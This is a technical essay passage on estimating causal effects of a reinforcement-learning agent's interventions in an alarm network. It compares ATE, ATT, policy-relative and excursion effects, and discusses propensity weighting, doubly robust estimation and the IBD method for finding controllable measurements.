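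Cai and colleagues define the ATE but estimate the ATT from the agent's own experience. The appendix to the first version of their paper omits the condition $I_i = 1$ from the ATT formula, which makes it the same as the ATE formula. As the example shows, this omission can halve the result.

"Treated" can mean two things. In the alarm method, a treated case is one in which the agent intervened. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) instead defines the effect on the treated by the "natural treatment value", the treatment a patient would have taken without any intervention. For an alarm, the natural value is whether it would have been on if left alone. The right-hand column of the table therefore shows the effect given a natural value of "on", and it equals the alarm method's ATT only if the agent never clears an alarm that is off.

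The right-hand column is more useful to an operator looking at an active alarm. The ATE depends on both the strength of a causal link and how often the alarm is on, which can change the order of the effects. If A were on only 10 per cent of the time, the ATE of A on B would shrink to −0.07, while the ATE of B on C would be −0.10, so B would seem to matter more. For active alarms, the effects would still be −0.70 and −0.60.

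The two kinds of number are related by a simple division. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (2022) divides the change in the average outcome by the change in how many people receive the treatment:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^*] - \mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[X^*] - \mathbb{E}[X]}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the treatment and the outcome without the intervention, and the starred versions are their values under it. If the treatment is "A is on", always clearing A lowers A's average from 0.5 to 0 and B's average by 0.35. The ratio is −0.35 / −0.5 = 0.70, which is the difference that A being on makes to B.

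The population should depend only on what was true before the agent acted. Suppose an analyst studies A's effect on D using only the steps after which B came on. Without an intervention, D is on in 54 per cent of those cases. After the operator clears A, B can only have come on by itself, and D is on in 10 per cent of them. The difference is −0.44, much larger in magnitude than the true average effect of −0.25, because the analyst selected cases by B, which A affects.

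*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in judgements about software agents. It defines the effect of swapping one action for another as the average change in the final outcome, which is whether the agent finds the right files, given only what happened before that step. In 499 episodes of this task, language models that judged which step was to blame systematically changed their answers when they could see the later steps. The defined effect could not be used to identify the decisive step either, because it was too weak to detect with a practical number of replays. The outcome of a whole episode is much further removed from a single action than the next state of an alarm is.

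### What the agent is compared with

The table compares clearing an alarm with leaving it alone. Leaving it alone is the natural control for an operator deciding whether to act, but an agent may not have that option. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, every action targets some alarm, so the closest the agent can come to doing nothing is to clear one that is already off.

When an agent does not clear A, it may clear something else instead. Suppose an agent in the four-alarm network clears B, C or D with equal probability whenever it does not clear A. The chance of C at the next step is 0.37 after it clears A, but averages 0.28 after the other actions because one of them clears B. Clearing A therefore appears to raise the chance of C by 9 percentage points, although A has no effect on C within one step. To avoid this error, one has to hold the agent's other interventions fixed or predict what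 would have happened if it had done nothing.

Another possible control is the opposite setting, so the comparison is between switching A off and switching it on. The effect on B is then −0.70 whether or not A was on to begin with, so it measures the causal link directly and does not depend on how common the alarm is. This is often the obvious comparison for a valve, but for an alarm it requires the operator to have a way to raise false alarms.

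Reinforcement learning already has a third control, which is the policy's usual behaviour. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, define the effect of action $a$ on any quantity $X$ in state $s$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid s]$$

The second term averages over the actions that the policy might take in $s$, including $a$ itself. When $X$ is the return (the discounted sum of future rewards), the formula gives the advantage function $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy in $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ first and then following the policy. Many algorithms use the advantage to decide which actions to make more likely. The formula can use ordinary conditional averages because Pan and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state and that there are no confounders.

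In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between "up", which gives a reward of 1, and "down", which gives 0, and its choice does not affect what comes later. The advantage of "up" is $1 - \pi(\text{up} \mid s)$. If the agent already chooses "up" 90 per cent of the time, the advantage is only 0.1. If it always chooses "up", the advantage is zero, although "up" still gives 1 more than "down".

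The same thing happens with alarms if the policy clears an active A 90 per cent of the time. The usual chance of B is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and clearing A has an effect of only −0.07. This correctly shows that clearing A more often would lower the chance of B only a little further. But if an agent used this measure to draw its causal graph, the arrow from A to B would weaken as the agent learned to clear A.

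*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses the advantage to split the return into a part caused by the agent's actions and a part outside its control. If A happens to stay off for a while, the resulting reward counts as luck, whereas a reward gained by clearing A at the right moment counts as skill. Credit for a good decision is a different quantity from the strength of a causal link, and measuring the two requires different controls.

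### The commonest outcome

Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a fourth control, the most common outcome over all the actions the agent could have taken. They wanted an agent to explore by seeking changes it could cause, so it had to separate its own effects from those of other moving things, such as a demon in their test world that moved by itself.

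They define the total effect of an action as the change in the state, $e_t(s,a) = s' - s$. The controlled effect subtracts the change that would normally have occurred:

$$e_c(s,a) = e_t(s,a) - \underset{a_i \in \mathcal{A}}{\text{mode}}\; e_t(s, a_i)$$

The mode is the most frequent value when each available action counts once. If the demon moves left whatever the agent does, moving left is the most common outcome, so subtracting the mode removes that movement from the agent's effects.

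Corcoll and Vicente considered using a special "do nothing" action as the control but rejected it because doing nothing also has effects. For example, an agent that stands still as an enemy approaches loses health. Compared with doing nothing, standing still has no effect by definition, so the agent bears no responsibility for an injury it could have avoided. If the control is instead the most common outcome across actions, the loss counts as the agent's doing when most other actions would have avoided the injury.

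The paper presents the advantage function as a case of the same idea. Both subtract a normal value from an outcome, and for the return, that normal value is $V(s)$. However, $V(s)$ is an average weighted by the policy, while the paper's treatment effect formula uses an unweighted mode. The two can differ widely when the policy strongly prefers one action or when rare actions have extreme results.

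Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I do that?*, replaced the mode with an average over the alternative actions. They also explained the problem with a weaker definition, which attributes an effect to the agent whenever some other action would have changed the outcome. Under that definition, an agent standing next to a box gets credit for the box staying still, because the agent could have pushed it. With a normal outcome as the control, the agent gets credit only for moving the box.

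Their other example is a bomb that injures the agent if it stays or moves left, but not if it moves right. They conclude that health normally stays the same, so the agent caused the injury, and escaping has no effect on health. This follows if the normal change is the mode across actions and most actions are safe, but not quite if it is the average. If two of five actions reduce health by one unit, the average change is −0.4. Staying then has an effect of −0.6, and escaping has an effect of +0.4.

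Both versions depend on which actions the designer includes. If three of the five actions led to the injury, injury would be the mode and so count as the normal outcome. Staying would then have no effect, and moving right would count as gaining health. Splitting one action into several near-identical ones could cause this reversal without changing anything in the world.

Taking the mode also requires care when outcomes are partly random. Corcoll and Vicente assumed deterministic transitions in their experiments and rounded the predicted changes to the nearest whole number before taking the mode. If the chance of an alarm fell from 0.4 to 0.1, that change would be rounded to zero.

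For the four-alarm network, suppose the agent can clear any one alarm or do nothing. Four of its five options leave A alone, so the mode of the expected outcomes matches the "leave alone" control:

| Control for clearing A, with B as the outcome | A was on | A was off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave A alone | −0.70 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Switch A on | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Usual behaviour of a policy that clears an active A 90 per cent of the time | −0.07 | 0 | −0.035 |
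| Commonest expected outcome over the five options, without rounding | −0.70 | 0 | −0.35 |

Corcoll and Vicente's objection to "do nothing" as the control is strong if the aim is to assign responsibility, and the same problem arises when choosing a baseline for an agent's side effects. The objection matters much less for learning a causal graph, because the control then only has to differ from the treatment in the value of $S_i$. Leaving the alarm alone meets this requirement whenever the alarm is on.

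### How long to wait

The effect of A on C is zero after one step because A reaches C only through B, which takes two steps. The two-step effect is the product of the effects along this path. Clearing A lowers the probability of B by 0.35, and the probability of C changes by 0.6 times as much, so the effect is −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21. If A is active, the effect is −0.70 × 0.6 = −0.42. After three steps, the effect is zero again because the alarms in this example have no memory and the later state of A is independent of the earlier one.

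The effect on B is likewise −0.35 after one step and zero after two. No single horizon shows every variable that A affects, so a method that finds ancestors by looking for non-zero effects can miss some. Cai and colleagues propose predicting the untreated outcome with a model of one-step transitions. Using that model for a single step would find A's effects on B and D but miss its effect on C.

Real alarms usually stay on for a while, which spreads an effect over several steps. *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments* (Lin and Ding, 2025) covers the case where an outcome depends linearly on its own past. The effect after $k$ steps is then the immediate effect multiplied by a coefficient for that delay. If half of each value carries over to the next step, an eighth of the immediate effect remains after three steps.

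One can also measure the outcome over a window, such as the number of the next three steps in which C is on. In the four-alarm network, clearing A lowers that count by 0.21 on average, and the agent can measure this without knowing in advance that the delay is two steps. A longer window captures slower effects but also includes more unrelated alarms and more of the agent's later actions.

### Carry-over from earlier actions

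An agent acts at every step, so the effects of one action may still be spreading when it takes the next. The notation $S_j(I_i = 1)$ doesn't show this overlap because it includes only a single treatment. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) replaces the single treatment with a treatment path $w_{1:t} = (w_1, \dots, w_t)$, which records whether the treatment occurred at each step so far. Bojinov and Shephard developed this approach partly to analyse experiments in which a hedge fund randomly assigned trading orders to people or computer algorithms over a year.

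An outcome at step $t$ can depend on any past treatment but not on future ones. With two options per step, it has $2^t$ potential values, one for each treatment path. After three steps there are eight paths, and the experimenter sees the outcomes of only one. An effect is the difference between the outcomes of any two paths, $Y_t(w_{1:t}) - Y_t(w'_{1:t})$, so there are many effects to choose from.

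Carry-over occurs in the alarm network when the treatment clears both A and B at once and the outcome is whether C is on one step later. The latest treatment affects C by stopping B from triggering it, and the previous treatment also affects C because clearing A makes B less likely to be on now.

| Previous step | Latest step | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Left alone | 0.37 |
| Cleared | Left alone | 0.16 |
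| Left alone | Cleared | 0.10 |
| Cleared | Cleared | 0.10 |

The effect of the latest treatment is −0.27 if the agent did nothing at the previous step, but only −0.06 if it had just cleared both alarms. The link from B to C is the same in both cases. The second treatment has a smaller effect because the first has already produced most of the possible reduction.

Bojinov and Shephard handle this by keeping the observed history up to the treatment in question and averaging over what might follow. For a treatment given one step before the latest one, with equal weights, the effect is

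$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_t(w^{\text{obs}}_{1:t-2}, 1, 0) - Y_t(w^{\text{obs}}_{1:t-2}, 0, 0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[Y_t(w^{\text{obs}}_{1:t-2}, 1, 1) - Y_t(w^{\text{obs}}_{1:t-2}, 0, 1)\big]$$

In the alarm example, the first bracket is 0.16 − 0.37 = −0.21 and the second is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so the effect is −0.105. Bojinov and Shephard acknowledge that their effects depend on the history that occurred, and compare this to the ATT's dependence on who received the treatment.

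Lin and Ding instead average over all the other treatments, earlier and later. The resulting effect doesn't depend on one particular history, but it generally depends on how often the experimenter gives the treatment. If the agent clears both alarms at random on half the steps, the average effect of the latest treatment is −0.165. If it does so on 90 per cent of the steps, the effect shrinks to −0.081. This dependence disappears when the effects of separate treatments simply add up, but here they don't, because an operator cannot prevent the same alarm twice.

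### Effects relative to an ongoing policy

Medical researchers face the same problem when they study phone apps that send messages many times a day. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomises whether to send a message at each of hundreds or thousands of moments. Researchers usually measure the causal excursion effect, where an excursion is a brief departure from the trial's policy.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes it as following the current schedule up to time $t-1$ and then departing from it, either to give the treatment or to withhold it. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025) measures the effect as a difference in average outcomes. For an outcome measured straight after the treatment, this is

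$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_t(W_{1:t-1}, 1) - Y_t(W_{1:t-1}, 0) \mid S_t = s,\ \text{available at } t\big]$$

The earlier treatments $W_{1:t-1}$ follow the trial's policy. If only the latest action can affect the outcome, the effect reduces to the standard treatment effect, as *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (2022) points out.

The condition on availability excludes moments when a treatment would be impossible or unsafe, such as when the user is driving. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, argue that an effect at those moments has no scientific interest, and that we could not identify it from the data without further assumptions. Similarly, an alarm that is off cannot be cleared. If we count an alarm as available only when it is on, we get the right-hand column of the four-alarm table.

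Lin and Qian work with yes-or-no outcomes and use the logarithm of a ratio instead of a difference. Clearing an active A cuts the chance of B from 0.8 to 0.1, so the effect is $\log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.08$. The choice of scale can change which effect looks larger. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is larger as a ratio than a fall from 0.8 to 0.5, but it prevents far fewer alarms.

An excursion effect shows whether the current policy would do better by giving the treatment more or less often in some situation. As Lin and Qian note, it does not compare always treating with never treating. It is therefore useful for gradually improving a policy, but awkward for an agent that is also learning a causal graph. As the agent gets better at clearing A, B is on less often, and the average effect of clearing B shrinks. The one-step effect of clearing an active B stays at −0.60 under any policy, because once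 B is on, C does not depend on anything earlier.

At longer horizons, the treatment effect also depends on the agent's later actions, even if we condition on the starting state. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2024) therefore specifies one policy for the steps before the treatment and another for the steps between the treatment and the outcome. The second could be the trial's own policy or no treatment. This second policy makes no difference when the outcome comes immediately after the treatment.

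*Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) extends this to outcomes far in the future by changing the policy at one step and leaving the others unchanged. In one of its examples, users tire of frequent messages, so the effect of one more message falls as the policy sends them more often.

In the four-alarm network, clearing A has an effect of −0.21 on the chance of C two steps later if the operator does nothing in between. If the policy clears B half the times it comes on, the effect is −0.105. If the policy always clears B in time, the effect is zero. An agent following that policy will find no sign that A can trigger C, although A could trigger C again if the agent stopped clearing B.

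## Estimating effects from the agent's own experience

The effects in the four-alarm network followed from probabilities we chose. A working agent has only its own record of which alarms were on, what it did and what happened next. For each step, that record contains one of the two potential outcomes. The agent can predict the other with a model or estimate it from similar steps. It can also choose some actions at random, which makes the treated and untreated steps more alike.

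### Bias from the policy

The simplest estimate compares how often B comes on after the agent clears A with how often B comes on after all other steps. Suppose the agent clears A on half the steps when A is on, and never when A is off. B comes on after 10 per cent of the treated steps. A is on in a third of the untreated steps, so B comes on after 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 33 per cent of them. The estimate is −0.23, but the ATT is −0.70 and the ATE is −0.35.

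The comparison fails because the agent treats only steps when A is on, which is also when B is most likely to follow. Among steps that began with A on, B follows 10 per cent of the treated steps and 80 per cent of the untreated ones. The difference is −0.70, the correct ATT.

| Clears A when it is on | Clears A when it is off | Raw difference in B | ATT | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of steps | Never | −0.23 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
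| 60% of steps | 20% of steps | −0.23 | −0.525 | −0.35 |
| 50% of steps | 50% of steps | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The policies in the top two rows produce the same raw difference but different ATTs, so we cannot correct the raw difference without knowing when the agent acted. In the bottom row, the agent ignores the state and all three numbers match.

The same bias can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose the agent clears B on half the steps when A is on, and never when A is off. D follows 60 per cent of the treated steps, because A is on in all of them, but only 27 per cent of the untreated steps. Clearing B therefore seems to raise the chance of D by 33 percentage points, although B has no effect on D. Again, the error disappears if we compare only steps with A on.

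This works because the agent's choice depended only on A and chance, so the comparison accounts for every cause of the action, as Schulte and Poupart require. Matching steps is easy with one alarm, but in Cai and colleagues' simulation the state has 1,800 dimensions and the policy can respond to any of them, so the agent will rarely find two steps that match exactly.

### Predicting the untreated outcome

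Cai and colleagues fill the gap with a model. They take every step at which the agent intervened on $S_i$, subtract a prediction of what $S_j$ would have been without the intervention, and average the differences:

$$\hat{C}^{\,\text{ATT}}_{S_i \to S_j} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k:\, I_i^{(k)} = 1} \Big[ S_j^{(k)}(I_i = 1) - \hat{S}_j^{(k)}(I_i = 0) \Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of treated steps. The agent observed the first term in the bracket, and the factored transition model predicts the second. For steps where A was on and the agent cleared it, an accurate model predicts an 80 per cent chance of B had the agent left A on. B actually followed 10 per cent of these steps, so the average difference is −0.70.

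The method estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) instead of the average treatment effect (ATE) because the outcomes with and without treatment can't both be observed at the same step. The ATT covers only steps where the agent intervened, so the agent has already seen the outcome with treatment and only the outcome without it must be predicted. The ATE would also require predicting what would have happened if the agent had intervened at all the other steps, including in states where it has never tried the action.

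The factored model also avoids the search for matching states. It predicts B from the values of B's parents alone, and each combination of those values will recur often even if the full state never repeats.

The prediction has to start from the state before the agent acted. If the log records A as already off, the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of B and the effect disappears. The data used to fit the model for B should also exclude steps at which the agent cleared B itself, because B's parents had no influence on it then.

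### How a wrong graph can preserve itself

The prediction depends on the causal graph that the agent is trying to learn. If the graph has no arrow from A to B, the model predicts B's overall frequency regardless of A, which is 27.5 per cent under the policy that clears an active A half the time. The estimated effect is then 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175, a quarter of the true ATT.

The estimate gets worse as the agent improves. If the agent clears an active A 90 per cent of the time, B's overall frequency falls to 13.5 per cent and the estimated effect shrinks to −0.035. An agent that ignores effects smaller than 0.05 would leave the arrow out, so its next model would make the same mistake. With unlimited data and no cut-off, the agent would eventually distinguish −0.035 from zero, but noise of a few percentage points is enough to hide the effect.

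A missing arrow can also lead the agent to infer a false one. Suppose the agent that clears B only when A is on has a graph with no arrow from A to D. Its model predicts D's overall frequency, 35 per cent, but D follows 60 per cent of the treated steps, so the agent concludes that clearing B raises the chance of D by 25 points. Adding an arrow from B to D and refitting the model does not correct this error. B's current state carries no information about A's current state, so the prediction stays at 35 per cent and the false effect at 25 points.

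Cai and colleagues later prune arrows that do not improve the model's fit, which might remove the false arrow. But to add the missing arrow from A to D, the agent has to clear A often enough to measure its effect. This seems to happen in their simulation, where agents that started with a random graph ended with one about as accurate as agents that started with a learned graph. The risk of an incorrect graph is greater for an agent that rarely tries some of its actions.

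### Weighting by the policy's probabilities

A different approach uses the propensity, $e(s)$, which is the probability that the policy intervenes in state $s$. *High Precision Causal Model Evaluation with Conditional Randomization* (2023) describes the most common version, inverse-probability weighting. Each case counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment it received:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \left[\frac{I^{(k)}\, Y^{(k)}}{e(s^{(k)})} - \frac{(1 - I^{(k)})\, Y^{(k)}}{1 - e(s^{(k)})}\right]$$

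$Y$ is the outcome, such as whether B comes on, and $T$ is the number of steps. If the agent treats one in five steps of a certain kind, each of those treated steps counts as five.

For the ATT, the treated steps already come from the right population, so only the untreated steps need adjusting. Treated steps get a weight of 1 and untreated steps get $e(s)/(1 - e(s))$, as *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability* (2020) sets out. Under the 60-and-20 policy in the table above, an untreated step has a weight of 1.5 if A was on and 0.25 if A was off. Weighting raises the frequency of B among the untreated steps from 33 to 62.5 per cent, and the estimate becomes 0.1 − 0.625 = −0.525, which is the correct ATT.

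This calculation uses no causal graph, so a missing arrow cannot bias it. It does need the probability that the policy gave each action when the agent took it. A replay buffer, the store of past experience from which many agents learn, mixes data from many successive policies. Cai and colleagues' algorithm stores the action, state, reward and next state, but not that probability, which would also need to be saved for weighting.

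Positivity can fail in either direction. For example, an agent that never clears A when it is off has no treated steps with A off, and no weighting can make up for the missing data. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) calls the ATE "inestimable" where only one of the two groups has cases. We can still get −0.35 if we assume that clearing an alarm that is already off does nothing, but that estimate then depends partly on the assumption.

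The ATT doesn't require treated counterparts for untreated steps with A off, because those steps get a weight of zero. Estimation still fails when treatment is certain. According to *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (2017), treated cases with a propensity close to 1 have no similar untreated cases from which to infer the missing outcome.

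As an agent gets better at clearing A, it leaves fewer untreated steps for comparison. If A is on at 1,000 steps and the agent clears it half the time, the 500 untreated steps give the chance of B with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the agent clears A 99 per cent of the time, there are ten untreated steps and the standard error is about 13 points. If it always clears A, there are no untreated steps. Cai and colleagues' estimator would still produce a number, because the model can extrapolate from older data, but the number alone would not show that the comparison was missing.

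A large set of actions also makes effects hard to estimate. Cai and colleagues list an exploration rate of 0.1, which ordinarily means that the agent acts at random on a tenth of its steps. With 900 actions, an action that the policy would not otherwise choose has a probability of 1 in 9,000. Positivity holds, but when the agent does take that action, the step gets a weight of 9,000 in the ATE estimate. If a causal mask also removes an action from the random choices, positivity fails for that action.

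Statisticians have several remedies for extreme weights. Overlap weights multiply the effect in each state by $e(s)(1 - e(s))$, so states where the agent nearly always or nearly never acts count for little. This keeps the weights bounded but changes the population over which the effect is averaged. Under the 60-and-20 policy, the overlap-weighted effect of A on B is −0.42, which lies between the ATE and the ATT. *One-step TMLE for weighted average treatment effects* (2026) interprets the overlap-weighted effect as an average that gives most weight to the cases whose treatment would change most if the odds of treatment shifted slightly for everyone. This average is useful for adjusting a policy, but it changes whenever the policy does. *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) instead uses weights that directly even out the recorded variables between the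 two groups, and finds that this often recovers the ATT even when overlap is poor.

### Using the model and the weights together

The model fails if the graph is wrong, and the weights are noisy if the policy is lopsided. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, use an estimator that combines the two. Their treatment is a review of an AI agent's next step, such as cancelling a customer's order, and they toss a fair coin at each eligible step to decide whether the review takes place. For each step, they calculate

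$$\hat{D} = \hat{m}(s,1) - \hat{m}(s,0) + \frac{I}{e(s)}\big[Y - \hat{m}(s,1)\big] - \frac{1-I}{1-e(s)}\big[Y - \hat{m}(s,0)\big]$$

where $\hat{m}(s,1)$ and $\hat{m}(s,0)$ are the model's predictions with and without treatment. The first two terms are the model's estimate of the effect. The other two correct it with the model's actual errors, weighted by the propensity.

We can apply this to the model whose graph has no arrow from A to B. The model predicts 0.275 with or without treatment, so its own estimate of the effect is zero. At steps when A is on, the treated half contributes 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175, which is the biased estimate from before. The untreated half contributes −(0.8 − 0.275) = −0.525. The sum is −0.70, which is the correct effect even though the model's graph is wrong.

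In general, when the propensities are known, the average stays correct whatever the model predicts, provided the model was not trained on the episode it is predicting. Sawarni and colleagues therefore divide their episodes into five groups and predict each group with a model trained on the other four. A better model only makes the estimate more precise. A reinforcement learner's propensities come from its own policy, so it could use the same correction to guard against errors from a wrong causal graph, though Cai and colleagues do not.

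The guarantee covers the effect of one intervention when the agent's later interventions follow the same random rule as before. Estimating the effect of clearing A when the operator does nothing afterwards also requires a model of how the later interventions changed the outcome, and errors in that model do bias the result. Sawarni and colleagues checked estimates of this second kind by running nine review policies directly, with 456 episodes each. The direct result fell within the model-based 95 per cent interval for eight of the nine.

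They also treat each episode, rather than each step, as one independent observation. Steps in the same episode share a history, so 100 steps from one alarm storm contain less information than 100 steps from different storms. Cai and colleagues' episodes last up to 100 steps, and a standard error that treated those steps as independent would probably be too small.

### Randomising the actions

These methods all correct for bias that the policy introduces into a comparison. If the agent acts at random for a while instead of following its policy, there is less bias to correct. *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a method that does this, called Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD). In robotics, an agent's many measurements often include distractors, which its actions don't affect, such as vibration from other machines. IBD finds the measurements that the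 agent can affect and hides the others before training starts.

Liu and colleagues call the measurements that the agent can affect its causal sphere of influence. Measurement $o^{(i)}$ belongs to it if there is some component $j$ of the action, some value $u$ and some horizon $h \geq 1$ for which

$$P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h} \mid do(a^{(j)}_t = u)\big) \neq P\big(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\big)$$

The agent collects two sets of 80 trajectories, each 200 steps long, from the same distribution of starting states. In the baseline set, it follows a simple untrained policy whose actions rise and fall in waves and depend only weakly on the state. In the intervention set, it draws every action uniformly at random. The two sets total 32,000 steps.

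For each measurement, IBD then calculates the average absolute change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each trajectory. The longer horizons catch effects that take several steps to appear. IBD uses a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally variable, to check whether the 80 baseline numbers differ from the 80 intervention numbers. If they do, the measurement must respond to the agent's actions, because the two sets differed only in how the agent chose its actions.

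With 50 distractors and one test each at the 5 per cent level, two or three distractors would pass by chance. IBD corrects for this in two steps. It first takes the smallest of a measurement's three p-values and multiplies it by three, because three horizons give three chances of a false alarm. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all the measurements and sets the cut-off so that, on average, at most 5 per cent of the accepted measurements are false discoveries. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on each other only in certain ways.

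A hidden common cause can make a variable correlate with the agent's actions even when the agent doesn't affect it, but it doesn't bias this test in the same way. For example, if the weather influences both the agent's usual actions and a temperature reading, the reading will correlate with the actions. IBD instead compares the reading across trajectories from two policies, and the reading behaves the same in both sets because the weather does.

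IBD tests whether actions affect a variable, not whether one variable affects another. In the alarm network, each alarm has its own action, so every alarm is within the sphere of influence and the method would keep them all. To find out what alarm A affects, the agent would have to randomise only the clearing of A and test the other alarms. Doing this separately for each of 18 alarm types, with one shared baseline and the same number of trajectories per set, would take 304,000 steps. Choosing a random alarm type at every step, as in a micro-randomised trial, would need fewer steps. The original 32,000 steps would then include about 1,800 treated steps for each type, but each effect would be relative to a background of other random interventions.

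### How well IBD worked

Liu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or an arm reach a target. They added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the real measurements. Some of the distractors imitated the statistics of real joints, and others drifted over the episode in the way that rewards tend to. In each setting, they trained the same learning algorithm on everything, on the measurements that IBD chose, and on the real measurements alone, which they call the oracle. IBD matched the oracle's return in 11 of 12 settings. The results with 50 distractors include its greatest success and its weakest results:

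| Task | Real measurements | All measurements | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by IBD | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacher_hard | 6 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| cheetah_run | 17 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| walker_walk | 24 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| finger_spin | 9 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| hopper_hop | 15 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Mutual information here measures how much a measurement reveals about the agent's actions. The selectors that used such passive statistics did badly even though Liu and colleagues gave them, but not IBD, the number of real measurements.

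One of the 11 matches is hopper_hop, where even the oracle learned almost nothing, so a perfect choice of measurements could not have helped. On walker_walk, the agent did better with all the measurements than with IBD's choice. Distractors seem to hurt mainly when they greatly outnumber the real measurements. On walker_walk, the return from using all the measurements fell only with 100 distractors, when it dropped to 414 while IBD scored 842.

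A poor selection may hurt performance more by leaving out real measurements than by letting in distractors. A rival selector, which learned to infer the action from the measurements before and after it, scored 28 on reacher_hard with 50 distractors. Two of its six choices were distractors, so it also missed two of the six real measurements. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the distractors. But on the same task with 100 distractors, IBD kept all the real measurements, let in about one distractor and scored 907.

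No real confounder affected the distractors in these tests. In another experiment on three tasks, Liu and colleagues added a hidden process that could influence the agent's baseline actions, drive 12 of the distractors, or both. They scored each selection by its F1, which combines the share of chosen measurements that are real with the share of real measurements that the method chose, and equals 1 for a perfect selection.

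Without the hidden process, selection by mutual information scored 0.919. When the process influenced both the actions and the distractors, its score fell to 0.403 and it accepted 8.5 of the 12 confounded distractors on average. IBD scored between 0.934 and 0.949 throughout. Confounding doesn't explain the whole fall, because the score for mutual information had already dropped to 0.724 when the process disturbed only the actions, which creates no common cause. Liu and colleagues did not train any agents in this experiment, so it shows only that IBD chose the right measurements.

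IBD also detected weak influence. When tested on added measurements that the agent partly controlled, it found all of them once the agent's share of the mixture reached about 5 per cent.

### What IBD needs, and what it misses

The agent must be able to override its usual actions during the test, and the causal structure must stay the same until the test is over, which rules out an alarm network that engineers are rewiring. Liu and colleagues also assume that an effect produces a statistical dependence, which is false if two causal paths cancel out.

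The trace must also show up in the statistic that IBD uses, which by default is the size of a measurement's changes. IBD can therefore miss an action that moves the average level without altering the size of the changes. For example, if an alarm is on with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the step before, its state differs between any two steps with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.42 for both $p = 0.7$ and $p = 0.3$. Random clearing could reduce the alarm from 70 to 30 per cent of steps without the default test detecting an effect.

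Liu and colleagues measured this weakness by adding six measurements in which actions changed only the average level. The default test found none of them on reacher_hard and 7 per cent or fewer on two other tasks. A second test, of the average level, found all six every time. Running both tests raised the F1 on reacher_hard from 0.64 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues recommend using both when the mechanism is unknown, although their main results use only the default. For on-off variables, it is natural to test the average level first.

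The false-discovery correction also missed its target of 5 per cent, as 8.7 per cent of the measurements accepted across the confounding experiments were false. This was probably because the distractors imitated real measurements, so the tests were not independent. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for any kind of dependence, removed every false discovery and reduced the share of real measurements found only slightly, from 97.5 to 95.4 per cent. Alarms that trigger each other are also far from independent, so the stricter correction looks like the better default for them.

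### Choosing a cut-off

In Cai and colleagues' theory, $S_i$ is an ancestor of $S_j$ if and only if the ATT is not zero. An estimate from real data is almost never exactly zero, so the agent needs a rule for deciding which effects are real. The paper gives no threshold or statistical test. The instructions for its official code, DMIRLAB-Group's *FaultAlarm_RL*, list settings for pruning strength and the number of actions the mask keeps, but no cut-off for effects. This makes the step hard to reproduce from the description alone. By contrast, FOCUS, a method for learning from logged data, calculates a p-value for each possible causal link and keeps the links whose p-values are below a chosen threshold (*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, Frontiers Journals, 2025).

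A fixed threshold on effect size ignores how much data was used to estimate the effect. Cai and colleagues list 512 steps of random sampling, or about 28 for each of the 18 alarm types. For an outcome that is on 35 per cent of the time, 28 treated steps give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Even if no alarm affected any other, roughly a third of the estimates would exceed 9 points in either direction.

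A significance test accounts for noise but not for bias from a wrong transition model. That bias doesn't shrink as data accumulates, so with 100,000 stored steps even a small bias will be statistically significant. A sensible rule would require both a significant result and an effect large enough to matter. Checking the arrows against steps at which the agent acted at random would also help, because the answer there depends less on the model.

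Testing more pairs also produces more false arrows. Eighteen alarm types form 306 ordered pairs, so testing each at the 5 per cent level would add about 15 false arrows if there were no true ones. If every alarm on every device were a separate variable, there would be 809,100 pairs and about 40,000 false arrows. Sawarni and colleagues report results for 49 overlapping groups of decisions in one experiment without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. They recommend confirming promising results in a new trial.

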